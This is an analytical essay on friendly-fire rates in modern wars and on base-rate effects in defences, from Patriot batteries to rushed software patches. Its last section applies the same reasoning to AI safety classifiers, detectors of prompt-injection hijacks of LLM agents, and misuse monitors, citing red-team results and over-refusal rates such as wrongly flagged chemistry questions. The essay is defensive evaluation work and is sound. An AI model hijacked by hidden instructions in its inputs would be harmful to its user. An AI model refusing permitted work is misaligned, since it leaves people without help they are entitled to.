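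Evidence from Europe also suggests a figure well above 2 per cent. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion*, from December 2025, quotes the historian Dermot Rooney on a Canadian study of Operation Veritable, an Allied offensive of 1945. Investigators examined fragments from wounds and attributed 7 to 21 per cent of Allied casualties to friendly artillery alone.

The surveys show that 2 per cent was a poor standard for judging the Gulf War. Friendly fire caused 11 to 14 per cent of all casualties in the surveys and 17 per cent in the Gulf, so the Gulf share was somewhat high rather than twelve times too high, as the 2 per cent standard had suggested. The surveys don't establish a normal share for all wars, because the American ones cover only a few units, mostly infantry in jungle, and their shares also depended on how many casualties the enemy caused.

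The gap is wider for deaths but also less certain. If the 148 deaths had been independent, a 95 per cent interval for the Gulf share would run from about 17 to 31 per cent. Three incidents caused nearly half the friendly-fire deaths, so the real uncertainty is greater, and chance alone may explain the difference between the Gulf figure and the 15 per cent on Bougainville.

### Was friendly fire worse than before?

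The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that "by any absolute measure" friendly fire was no worse in the Gulf than in earlier wars, and its historical cases support this conclusion. On 25 July 1944, American aircraft bombing German positions in Normandy killed 111 of their own side and wounded 490. A year earlier, American ships and troops off Sicily shot down 23 of their own transport aircraft, and 141 paratroopers and aircrew died. Each incident killed at least three times as many people as friendly fire did in the whole Gulf War. On one day in August 1944, a single British division reported 40 attacks by friendly aircraft, more than American forces suffered in the entire Gulf campaign.

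The Second World War was also far larger and longer than the Gulf War, so a higher count does not mean a higher rate. The Office of Technology Assessment hypothesized that rates might have peaked in the Second World War, when the destructive power of weapons grew faster than crews' ability to aim them. As evidence, it noted that the only friendly-fire incident from artillery in the Gulf War was the shell that burst early. But it did not calculate rates for the two wars.

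### The dispute over the denominator

The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which produced *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, objected in April 1992 to measuring friendly fire as a share of American casualties. It preferred to measure it as a share of all the casualties American forces had caused. On its figures, they had caused 107 on their own side and at least 20,000 among the enemy. By this measure, the friendly fire rate was about 0.5 per cent instead of 17 per cent.

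The Office of Technology Assessment replied in 1993 that the right comparison depends on the war. Against an equal enemy, such as the Soviet Union and its allies, the outcome would depend partly on which side lost forces faster, so the calculation should include enemy losses. In the Gulf, American victory was much less in doubt, and the main question was how many Americans would die achieving it. Planners should then address the causes of American casualties in order of importance, so they need to know what share each cause accounts for. The Office added that neither measure was adequate alone, partly because very strict precautions against friendly fire can let the enemy kill more soldiers than the precautions save.

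Friendly fire's share of American casualties shows how much of the harm to American troops would disappear if friendly fire stopped. The Army's measure shows how much of the harm done by American weapons fell on friendly troops. If the Iraqis had killed ten times as many Americans, friendly fire's share of American deaths would have dropped from 24 to 3 per cent, while the Army's figure would have stayed the same. If American forces had caused twice as many Iraqi casualties, the Army's figure would have halved without any change to the 24 per cent.

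The Army's measure also requires a count of enemy casualties, which is hard to obtain. Sa'adah rejected the measure because nobody can make that count complete, and he warned that it would encourage dishonest reports. Steinweg liked the principle and recommended the measure for training exercises, where instruments can record every hit. He argued that in a real war, even a complete count would include soldiers who were never targets for American tank crews. An Iraqi soldier's death in an air raid 200 miles behind the front, for example, is not evidence of how accurately those crews identified targets.

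Estimates of Iraqi losses vary widely. *The Wages of War*, from the Project on Defense Alternatives, puts Iraqi deaths in the main ground battles at 5,500 to 7,000, with further deaths in artillery barrages and attacks on retreating columns. Steinweg used 100,000 Iraqi casualties as an illustration, which would lower the Army's figure to 0.1 per cent. The figure is below 1 per cent with either 20,000 or 100,000 casualties, so the Army's main claim holds, but a fivefold uncertainty makes the measure almost useless for comparing wars.

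The Army's measure doesn't solve the problem of a missing enemy either. In August 1943, 35,000 American and Canadian troops landed in thick fog on Kiska, an island off Alaska, expecting to fight the Japanese, but there were none on the island. By the time the shooting stopped a day later, 28 men were dead and 50 wounded. Steinweg attributes all 78 casualties to friendly fire. On that count, friendly fire caused 100 per cent of the landing force's casualties, and 100 per cent of the people the force hit were its own troops. The casualty rate was about two per 1,000 troops.

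## Did speed, range and a weak enemy make the errors themselves more frequent?

The rates Syms calculated for British forces are better evidence than the Gulf War's 24 per cent of how often troops fired on their own side. He worked at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, which has collected friendly-fire records since 1996.

### Incidents per unit-day

Dstl's catalogue began as an unofficial project. By 2008 it held about 2,600 events from more than 300 sources, including general histories, obituaries and web pages. Official records were a poor source, partly because officers writing war diaries avoided speculating about incidents whose cause was still uncertain.

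The number of recorded events in each decade depends heavily on who looked for them. A small peak in the 1810s comes almost entirely from one officer's research on Waterloo. The Los Angeles Times (1991) compared 28 incidents from the Gulf War with 90 from Vietnam and 173 from the Second World War and concluded that mistaken attacks had become much more frequent, but the older figures came from Shrader's collection of examples. Dstl has since found 1,130 incidents from the Second World War, more than six times as many.

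Syms therefore compared only three recent campaigns, for which he thought Dstl knew of most incidents and all the fatal ones. The counts include near misses.

| British campaign | Unit-days | Incidents | Incidents per unit-day | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 242 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.05–0.13 |
| Kuwait, 1991 | 87 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.36 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 637 | 46 | 0.07 | 0.05–0.10 |
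| Normandy, 1944 (sample from one division) | – | – | about 0.1 | – |

The rate in Kuwait was 2.8 times the rate in the Falklands and 3.2 times the rate in Iraq. The intervals assume that incidents are independent and that their counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. On that assumption, the interval for the Kuwait-to-Iraq ratio is 1.9 to 5.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Clustering would widen the interval, but incidents would have to come in groups of about five before chance became a plausible explanation. The difference between the Falklands and Iraq is well within the margin of error.

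In his slides, Syms called the rates similar, although he gave a range of 0.05 to 0.25 per unit-day and noted "marked effects of operational tempo". The rates for the Falklands, Iraq and Normandy were similar, but the rate for Kuwait was not.

Syms inferred from the match with Normandy that the rate depends more on human factors than on technology. He thought people's tendency to make mistakes under stress when information is missing or ambiguous had stayed constant. But technology may have had large effects that cancelled each other out. Syms thought that satellite navigation had helped and that thermal sights, which show heat instead of light, had sometimes made things worse. Researchers also know more about recent incidents, especially near misses, so the true rate could have fallen since 1944 even though the recorded rates are similar.

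Evidence on causes supports part of his argument. Gadsden and Outteridge describe a study of ten incidents between 1991 and 2003, in which analysts identified 200 contributing factors. Only five concerned equipment or technology, while 42 concerned communications and information. The analysts classified the factors using their own judgement. Even if they classified them correctly, speed and range could still matter, because a gunner with less time or a worse view is more likely to make a human error.

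### Tempo

Tempo is the pace at which a force moves and fights. Syms described the British campaign in Kuwait as "short and sharp", with all 87 unit-days falling within five days. The Falklands campaign slowed down between its two phases. In Iraq in 2003, British units largely took over positions from American units.

However, unit-days don't measure how often units fought. If battalions in Kuwait fought about three times as many engagements per day as those in Iraq, they made no more errors per engagement, and a faster campaign would have fit the same number of errors into fewer days. Gadsden and Outteridge describe the 2003 campaign as a war of manoeuvre with relatively few battles, so a force can move quickly without fighting often.

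The dates of the American incidents in 1991 raise the same problem. The list that the Office of Technology Assessment reprints shows 11 incidents and 15 deaths in the 38 days before the ground offensive, then 16 incidents and 20 deaths in the four days of the offensive. Incidents per day rose about 14-fold, but by then far more Americans were within range of each other's guns.

The 15 earlier deaths also show that friendly fire did not require a rapid advance. On 17 February, a week before the offensive, American troops near the Saudi border reported enemy vehicles to their north. Apache helicopters went to look and found two vehicles that seemed to match the reports. The vehicles were American, and an Apache fired two missiles at them, killing two soldiers and wounding six. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that human error was the primary cause.

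Better evidence that tempo causes errors comes from changes within a single campaign. In 1939 German infantry used coloured panels to show pilots where they were. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the panels worked in Poland until the Polish defences broke and the German army began to move quickly. The 10th Panzer Division then reported "constant" attacks by German aircraft. In France the following year, the Germans set safety lines to keep pilots from bombing their own troops. These also worked at first, but mistaken attacks increased sharply once the army was deep in French territory.

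The pilots had never been good at recognising tanks, but the panels and lines had made recognition less important. When troops moved faster than anyone could update the lines, pilots again had to rely on what they could see. There are no figures for how many attacks they flew before and after each breakthrough, so more flying near friendly troops may explain part of the increase. The enemy was collapsing at the same time. But the pilots, aircraft and training were much the same before and after, which makes this a better test than a comparison between wars.

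Allied experience in 1944 was similar but less clear. The British division that reported 40 attacks by friendly aircraft in one day did so in August, as the armies moved rapidly out of Normandy. Also that month, American troops burned yellow smoke to mark their positions while the Royal Air Force was using it to mark targets. In November, before an attack towards the Roer river in Germany, the front was nearly static. The Allies marked it with giant fluorescent panels, a line of tethered balloons and red smoke shells, and the bombing went well.

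Three months of practice may have helped as much as the static front did. The front was also static on 25 July, when American aircraft bombed their own troops near Saint-Lô in Normandy. Wind blew dust from the first bombs back over the American lines, and later crews aimed at the dust.

A fast tempo can also increase the number of errors per engagement by tiring people. Steinweg reports that performance starts to suffer significantly after 18 to 24 hours of continuous operations and falls by 25 per cent for each further day without sleep. Judgement deteriorates before manual skill, so an exhausted crew can still load and fire efficiently when it can no longer keep track of who is where. CALL, the Army's lessons-learned centre, lists short planning time and a failure to rehearse among the conditions that lead to friendly fire. Most of the ground incidents in the Gulf happened on the third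 and fourth days of the offensive, which is consistent with fatigue, but much of the heaviest fighting also took place then.

### Attack and defence

Data on shots are rarely available from real wars, but training exercises record them. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, weapons fire coded laser pulses, sensors on the targets register hits, and computers try to match each hit to the vehicle that fired. Steinweg, citing Army studies from 1986 to 1990, reports that troops aimed 5.6 per cent of their recorded shots at their own side when defending a sector and 25.4 per cent in deliberate attacks.

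*Introduction and Historical Perspective* reports that deliberate attacks, which a unit prepares thoroughly using detailed intelligence, were riskier than hasty attacks or advances to find the enemy. If haste were the main cause of errors, we would expect the opposite. The newsletter attributes the higher risk to crowding, because a deliberate attack brings many units and weapons together, while a hasty one usually begins with a small group moving along a single route.

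Historical cases seem to contradict the finding that attack is riskier than defence. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed incidents from many wars and found friendly fire "just as likely during offense or defense". *Introduction and Historical Perspective* offers a way to reconcile the two findings, stating that friendly-fire rates are three times as high in attack, but defenders fire much more, so the number of friendly casualties is almost the same. In its example, 15 per cent of 100 hits in attack and 5 per cent of 300 hits in defence both come to 15 hits on friends.

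On those figures, a shot fired in attack is three times as likely to be a mistake as one fired in defence, but an attack produces no more mistakes than a defence. The percentage of mistaken shots is lower in defence because defenders hit the enemy more often. That percentage can therefore mislead just as a share of casualties can, since both depend on the number of enemy targets.

In *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, Goldsmith (1986) examined 116 exercise battles at the same centre, in which 3.6 per cent of artillery missions landed on or near friendly forces. These errors were about as common in attack as in defence, and the unit made more difference than the type of battle. According to *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, the best units had such a mission in only a quarter of their battles, while some had at least one in every battle.

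These results may not carry over to war. Gadsden and Outteridge point out that trainers may deliberately present friendly vehicles as targets, and that soldiers may be "settling scores from conversations in the bar the night before". At the National Training Center, dust could block the lasers where a real shell would have passed through, so the centre probably missed some mistakes made in poor visibility.

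### Range and visibility

In 1991 senior officers told the Los Angeles Times that friendly fire was inevitable partly because American weapons could strike beyond the range of sight. The exercise data give this theory some support. *Introduction and Historical Perspective* reports that troops at the National Training Center fired fewer shots beyond 2,000 metres, but a higher proportion of those shots were at friendly forces.

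Most mistaken shots were still at targets within 1,500 metres, because most shots of any kind were. The Gulf War incidents follow the same pattern. By the newsletter's count, there were 12 Army incidents in which vehicle crews fired directly at targets they could see. Up to ten of these happened within about 1,500 metres, and all but one happened at night. Dust, smoke, rain or fog obscured the view in almost every case.

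Distance alone therefore doesn't explain most of the errors. The danger comes from crews being able to hit targets they cannot identify, which in fog can happen at a few hundred metres. Thermal sights increased this danger by letting gunners find and hit targets in the dark that appeared only as what Syms calls "hot blobs".

A heat image is sometimes enough to identify a vehicle as friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an American tank unit that had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. The unit had confirmed by radio that all nearby friendly forces were behind it. A gunner noticed that the vehicles' wheels looked hot, as those of American infantry fighting vehicles did, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to American scouts who had got ahead of him.

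Gadsden and Outteridge report that a British tank commander near Basra in March 2003 saw hotspots, took them for enemy soldiers and got permission to fire. His first round injured several men from another British unit. The crew did not realise its mistake in time, and a second round a few minutes later killed two. The official inquiry found that accurate plotting would have shown the target was on the friendly side of a canal.

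Better information about location might prevent more errors than better sights. Goldsmith found 18 mistaken kills by vehicles in 83 exercise battles. In half of the kills, the crew would have held fire if it had known where neighbouring units were. In another third, the crew would have needed to know the positions of individual friendly vehicles. In the remaining sixth, friendly vehicles were close to the enemy, and the crew would have needed a device to tell them apart.

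More powerful weapons can also increase casualties without causing more errors. In the past, a crew that opened fire on friends could sometimes stop before it hit them, but the Office of Technology Assessment notes that the first shot is now often fatal. In Salon (2009), the historian Geoffrey Wawro argued that "one tiny mistake results in heavy casualties". Deadlier weapons would raise friendly-fire deaths without changing Syms's rate, which counts a near miss and a destroyed tank as one incident each.

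### From artillery and bombs to tank guns

In earlier wars, most friendly fire came from aircraft and from artillery crews who could not see their targets. According to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2002), aircraft caused 37 per cent of incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, artillery 36 per cent, and other ground weapons 22 per cent. In the Gulf War, aircraft caused 33 per cent, artillery only 4 per cent, and other ground weapons 59 per cent. StrategyPage is a military news site, but its Gulf figures roughly match the Pentagon's list.

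The ratio of ground-weapon incidents to aircraft incidents rose from about 0.6 in the earlier wars to 1.8 in the Gulf. The near disappearance of artillery incidents raised the shares of the other kinds, but it would not have changed this ratio. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Large tank battles at night also gave tank crews many opportunities to make this error.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that artillery crews may have made fewer mistakes because navigation, communication and aiming had improved. They also had fewer chances to make them. *Introduction and Historical Perspective* explains that American artillery fired mainly before the ground offensive and at retreating Iraqis, well away from American troops in contact with the enemy.

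Artillery still endangered friendly infantry who fought close to its targets. The newsletter cites a 1990 study of another American training centre, where lightly equipped troops practised close combat. Artillery and other indirect fire caused 81 per cent of friendly-fire casualties there. Commanders then became stricter about approving each artillery mission, and by 1992 indirect fire caused about as many friendly-fire incidents as direct fire. Total friendly fire at the centre had fallen by about 40 per cent since the Gulf War, so friendly fire from indirect weapons had declined in absolute terms as well as in its share of the total.

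### A weak enemy

Syms judged that British forces faced a less capable enemy in Iraq in 2003 than in 1991, yet their rate of friendly-fire incidents was less than a third of the 1991 rate and the lowest of the three campaigns. Friendly fire still caused 43 per cent of British deaths from enemy action or friendly fire.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of a weak enemy, because the British campaign was also slower in 2003. But it shows that a weaker enemy doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate.

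A weak enemy can even make errors less likely, because it leaves more time to check. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in many of the friendly fire incidents in the Gulf War, the shooter was in no immediate danger and could have waited. Iraqi aircraft posed so little threat that American commanders could set very restrictive rules for firing at any aircraft, and friendly fire brought none down. But such rules depend on the people and systems that apply them. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft even though the Iraqi air threat was again weak.

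But troops who expect an enemy may see one even when few are around. On 30 March 2003, the crew of a British landing craft on a river in southern Iraq came under fire and reported an unidentified boat heading towards British troops at a crossing. Gadsden and Outteridge write that the troops were "already primed" to see a hostile boat when a second British landing craft came into view. The troops fired missiles and machine guns at it, and a Royal Marine died. The landing force on Kiska had made the same kind of mistake in 1943.

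### Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001

American dominance does not seem to be enough to produce a high share of friendly fire, because the share did not stay high after 2001. In 2002 StrategyPage described the fighting in Afghanistan as following the pattern of the Gulf War, when friendly fire caused 17 per cent of casualties, but later figures were much lower. Catherine Webb and Kate Hewett of the Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory counted 55 Army friendly-fire incidents between September 2001 and March 2008, which killed 30 soldiers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their study. StrategyPage (2010) put this at about 1 per cent of combat deaths.

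That percentage is doubtful. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2011) repeats it, but also says that friendly fire caused 7 per cent of casualties in Iraq and 11 per cent in Afghanistan, without explaining the difference. The same article gives 49 per cent for the Gulf War, nearly three times the official share of casualties.

Official counts were also incomplete. In 2007 the Marine Corps raised its count of friendly-fire incidents since 2001 from 2 to 23, and of casualties from 19 to 82, according to StrategyPage's *Morale* (2007). If the Army had missed deaths in the same proportion as the Marines had missed casualties, its share would rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, still far below the Gulf War's 24 per cent.

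The share was probably low mainly because the enemy killed many more Americans. If 30 deaths were 1 per cent of the total, about 3,000 soldiers died in combat. Insurgents had less firepower than the Americans, but they could still plant roadside bombs and ambush patrols.

Errors probably became rarer too. Salon reported that official Army figures showed friendly fire killed fewer soldiers in six years in Iraq than American forces had lost to it in the six-week Gulf War. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Friendly fire still deadly in today's wars*, the analyst Loren Thompson credited digital networks that show troops where friendly units are. An Army officer had warned Stars and Stripes (2003) that such systems were "not a panacea", because not everyone on the battlefield would have the equipment. The fighting also changed, and soldiers on patrol had fewer chances to repeat the errors that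 tank crews made in night battles.

Webb and Hewett also found that incidents increased between 2004 and 2007. According to FAS, they reported that experts suspected a high tempo and reliance on technology had contributed. But the counts don't account for how often soldiers fought, so incidents may have increased simply because there was more fighting.

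## When can a defence do more harm than the attacks that remain?

When real threats are rare, nearly everything a defence encounters is harmless, so even a very low error rate can produce as many mistakes as correct responses. American Patriot missile batteries had this problem in Iraq in 2003.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a system of radars, computers and missiles that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In 2003 it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles but not aircraft, though its batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and that none did any damage.

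Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) reports that the system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Hawley puts the "fratricide rate" at 18 per cent, because two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, so the same two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties.

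Suppose Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all and made the same number of errors per sortie. Three crew members would still have died, but friendly aircraft would have been 2 of 902 targets, or 0.2 per cent. If Iraq had fired no missiles, three crew members would still have died, and friendly aircraft would have been 100 per cent of the targets.

Two errors are too few to fix either figure precisely. They are compatible with an underlying rate of between one in 5,700 and one in 170,000 sorties, and between 2 and 52 per cent of engagements. The error rate is much lower if each sighting counts separately, because several of the 60 Patriot units could track the same flight. The Board thought units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the error rate at about one in a million or lower.

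### The probability that a target is friendly

Let F be the number of friendly aircraft that pass a defence and f the probability that it fires on any one of them. Let E be the number of enemy missiles or aircraft and h the probability that it fires on any one of those. On average it will fire on F × f friends and E × h enemies, so the probability that a given target is friendly is

Ff/(Ff + Eh).

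For Patriot, F is 41,000, f is one in 20,500, E is nine and h is 1, which gives 2/(2 + 9), or 18 per cent. There was only about one real threat for every 4,600 friendly flights, so a defence that left 99.98 per cent of those flights alone would still have shot down about as many friends as enemies.

The formula gives only the chance that a shot is a mistake. The harm a defence does is Ff multiplied by the average harm of hitting a friend. If every engagement succeeds, the remaining attacks are the E(1 − h) that the defence fails to engage, and their total harm is that number multiplied by the average harm each one does. In Iraq the remaining attacks did no harm, so a single error was enough for the defence to do more harm than they did.

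The coalition may still have been better off with Patriot. That depends on how the three deaths compare with the harm the nine intercepted missiles would have done. Nobody knows what they would have hit, but if they would have killed more than three people in total, the batteries saved more lives than they took. The Board called the missile defence "a substantial success".

### Automatic operation designed for heavy attack

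The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls behind the shootdowns. First, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and to headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". Third, the Army's way of operating Patriot was poorly suited to the war. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software.

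The Board thought a heavy missile attack would require such an automated design. If hundreds of missiles are arriving, a crew can't deliberate over each one, and most objects the software classifies as missiles will be missiles. But in 2003 there were nine engagements in 30 days, among 41,000 friendly flights. The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

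Hawley traces the errors to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified targets, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operators did not learn about it in training. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged units to trust the system "without question". Army investigators criticised the training for relying on rote drills.

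The low base rate therefore explains why two errors made up 18 per cent of engagements, but not why they happened at all. A reliable identification system might have made no errors over the same 41,000 flights.

### The Gettysburg and the Truman

Human control does not guarantee better identification. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from its own strike group as they returned to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected, and another narrowly missed the second.

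The strike group was under attack from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the group had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones. The two jets bring the number of known targets to six, at least two of which were friendly.

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook friendly fighter jets for anti-ship missiles, and investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The ship's identification equipment had faults, but sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes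 the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge the decision forcefully. The Defense Science Board had recommended more operator control for Patriot, but such control helps only if someone uses it to stop a mistake. Kuwaiti air defences made a similar error in March 2026.

The Truman lost two more F/A-18s on the same deployment. On 28 April 2025 sailors were moving a jet in the hangar when the carrier turned sharply to avoid a ballistic missile. Nobody had warned them about the turn, the jet's brakes failed, and it rolled into the sea. On 6 May a cable used to stop landing aircraft gave way, partly because of poor maintenance, and another jet went overboard. The carrier had also collided with a merchant ship in February.

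The carrier lost three jets, none of them shot down by the Houthis. Friendly fire caused one loss, and the Navy attributes the other two to accidents. If the April loss is attributed to brake failure, all three were self-inflicted. If it is attributed to the incoming missile, because the jet would otherwise have stayed on board, only two were.

### Stricter checks can cost lives

The Office of Technology Assessment drew the trade-off between friendly fire and enemy fire as a curve. As checks before firing become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall, but losses to the enemy rise because hesitation gives the enemy more chances to kill. Total losses first fall and then rise, and the best policy is the one that keeps them lowest.

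The Office's curve has no numbers, so the table uses invented ones. The weak enemy kills a tenth as many people as the strong one at every level of checking.

| Checks before firing | Deaths from friendly fire | Deaths from a strong enemy | Total, strong enemy | Deaths from a weak enemy | Total, weak enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 400 | 560 | 40 | 200 |
| Light | 80 | 430 | **510** | 43 | 123 |
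| Moderate | 40 | 490 | 530 | 49 | 89 |
| Strict | 20 | 610 | 630 | 61 | **81** |
| Very strict | 10 | 850 | 860 | 85 | 95 |

The best checks are light against the strong enemy and strict against the weak one. Moving from light to moderate checks prevents 40 deaths from friendly fire in either case. The delay leads to 60 deaths when the enemy is strong but only six when it is weak.

A force that prepared for the strong enemy and kept its light checks against the weak one would lose 123 people, instead of the 81 it would lose with the best setting, and friendly fire would cause 65 per cent of the deaths. This is close to the Defense Science Board's diagnosis of Patriot. But friendly fire's share of deaths also rises when commanders choose the best setting for each enemy, from 16 per cent against the strong one to 25 per cent against the weak one, even though the number of friendly-fire deaths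 falls from 80 to 20. A high share therefore does not by itself show that the checks are too loose.

The Office thought that more conservative rules for firing might reduce total American casualties when American forces could see and shoot much further than the enemy. But it cautioned that fighting the Gulf War more slowly might have let the Iraqi army escape encirclement. It also cited an allegation that strict identification rules had spared an Iraqi fighter that later shot down an American jet, though the Pentagon believed a surface-to-air missile was responsible.

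The best setting also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let C be the harm from shooting down a friend and D the harm from letting an enemy through. If firing would certainly stop an enemy, then firing minimises expected harm whenever the probability that the target is hostile exceeds C/(C + D). If losing a carrier would be 99 times as bad as losing a jet, that threshold is only 1 per cent. This is why, as the Office explains, the US Navy in wartime treats an unknown aircraft approaching a carrier as hostile until it is shown not to be. Air forces that defend a large area with several layers of weapons can assume the opposite, because a later layer may stop an enemy that the first one lets through.

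People don't apply such a threshold consistently. The Office reports that in training exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. The Gettysburg crew's mistake fits this pattern, although many other things went wrong that night.

Some measures could reduce friendly fire without giving enemy missiles more time. For example, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

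### Outages from hurried patches

Organisations that repair software face a similar choice between speed and testing. The longer they test a patch (an update that fixes a flaw), the less likely it is to break something, but the more time attackers have to use the flaw.

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that need patches. *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a record at the time. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the October figure at about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix is as likely to cause an outage as before, eight times as many fixes will cause about eight times as many outages, and haste could also make each fix riskier.

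A series of outages hit large American organisations in November 2026. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott, United Airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency. The FAA outage halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused any of the outages.

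The NSA outage has the clearest link to patching. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources gave the same explanation.

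The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Stanciuc cites a Washington Sun report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives had also privately blamed rushed fixes. Publicly, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI did not cause the outage, but it did not say what the fix was for.

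The Associated Press report also describes one attack, a breach of an unclassified CIA system. The other seven disruptions it covers had no known attacker. This share can't show how cyberattacks compare with errors in general, because an outage is obvious to millions of people while a data theft can stay secret.

These outages also differ from Patriot's errors because the threat was growing. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who said faster patching might cause more outages but was still "vital". Google reported that hackers were using AI to study patches and identify the flaws they fix, so an organisation that delays installing a published patch may be in more danger than before. On the Office of Technology Assessment's curve, a stronger attacker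 makes lighter checks the better choice. Showing that organisations patched too quickly would require comparing the outages with the break-ins the patches prevented, which nobody has counted.

In these cases, AI found the flaws, and repairing them caused the trouble. Errors that AI agents make in their own work are a separate problem.

### False alarms from AI classifiers

AI companies use classifiers, programs that label requests as harmful or harmless, to stop people from misusing their models. The formula for Patriot applies here too, with harmless requests in place of friendly aircraft and harmful requests in place of enemy missiles.

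In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. On a service with 100 million queries a day, that would reduce daily refusals from 380,000 to 50,000.

These figures include correct refusals as well as mistakes, and the same flag rate could reflect very different shares of each. If one query in 100,000 was harmful and the classifier caught them all, 98 per cent of its refusals were wrong, but if one in 2,000 was harmful, every refusal could have been right.

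Companies also need to detect attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to turn an AI agent against its user. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agent behaviour. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases. They calculated that if attackers had hijacked only 2 per cent of sessions, one of their own detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. The other rows in the table follow from the same error rates.

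| Hijacked share of sessions | Correct share of alerts | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 16% | 43% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about 250 |

A buyer who saw only the balanced-test result would expect four in five alerts to be correct. Abbasi and colleagues also found that, with hijacks still at 2 per cent, the share of alerts that were correct varied between 3.9 and 11.7 per cent as they changed the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

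Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor from the company Reflection AI that caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions. If those rates held for whole sessions and one session in 1,000 was harmful, about 98 per cent of the monitor's flags would be wrong. The true figure could well be lower, because Alfano and colleagues deliberately used harmless sessions that were hard to classify.

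False alarms affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of questions in a basic chemistry test and 26 per cent in an expert-level one. A low average across all traffic can therefore hide a high error rate for a small group of specialists. In the paper's tests, larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

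A flag can also be correct but of little use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful requests the AI model was about to decline anyway. Interrupting those users, or sending their conversations to a human reviewer, takes time and adds little protection.

A second check can reduce false alarms without letting everything through. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a first stage that used little compute sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more accurate second stage, which cleared about 99 per cent of what it received. Testers trying to defeat the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer refusals weakened the defence.

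We don't know how much harm wrongful blocks do. One refusal may delay someone by a few seconds while they rephrase a question, and another may stop someone from repairing a network during an attack, but a count of wrongful blocks treats them the same. People who give up or switch to another service may never complain. The harm that classifiers prevent is just as uncertain, because few people can say what a blocked user would have done with an answer.

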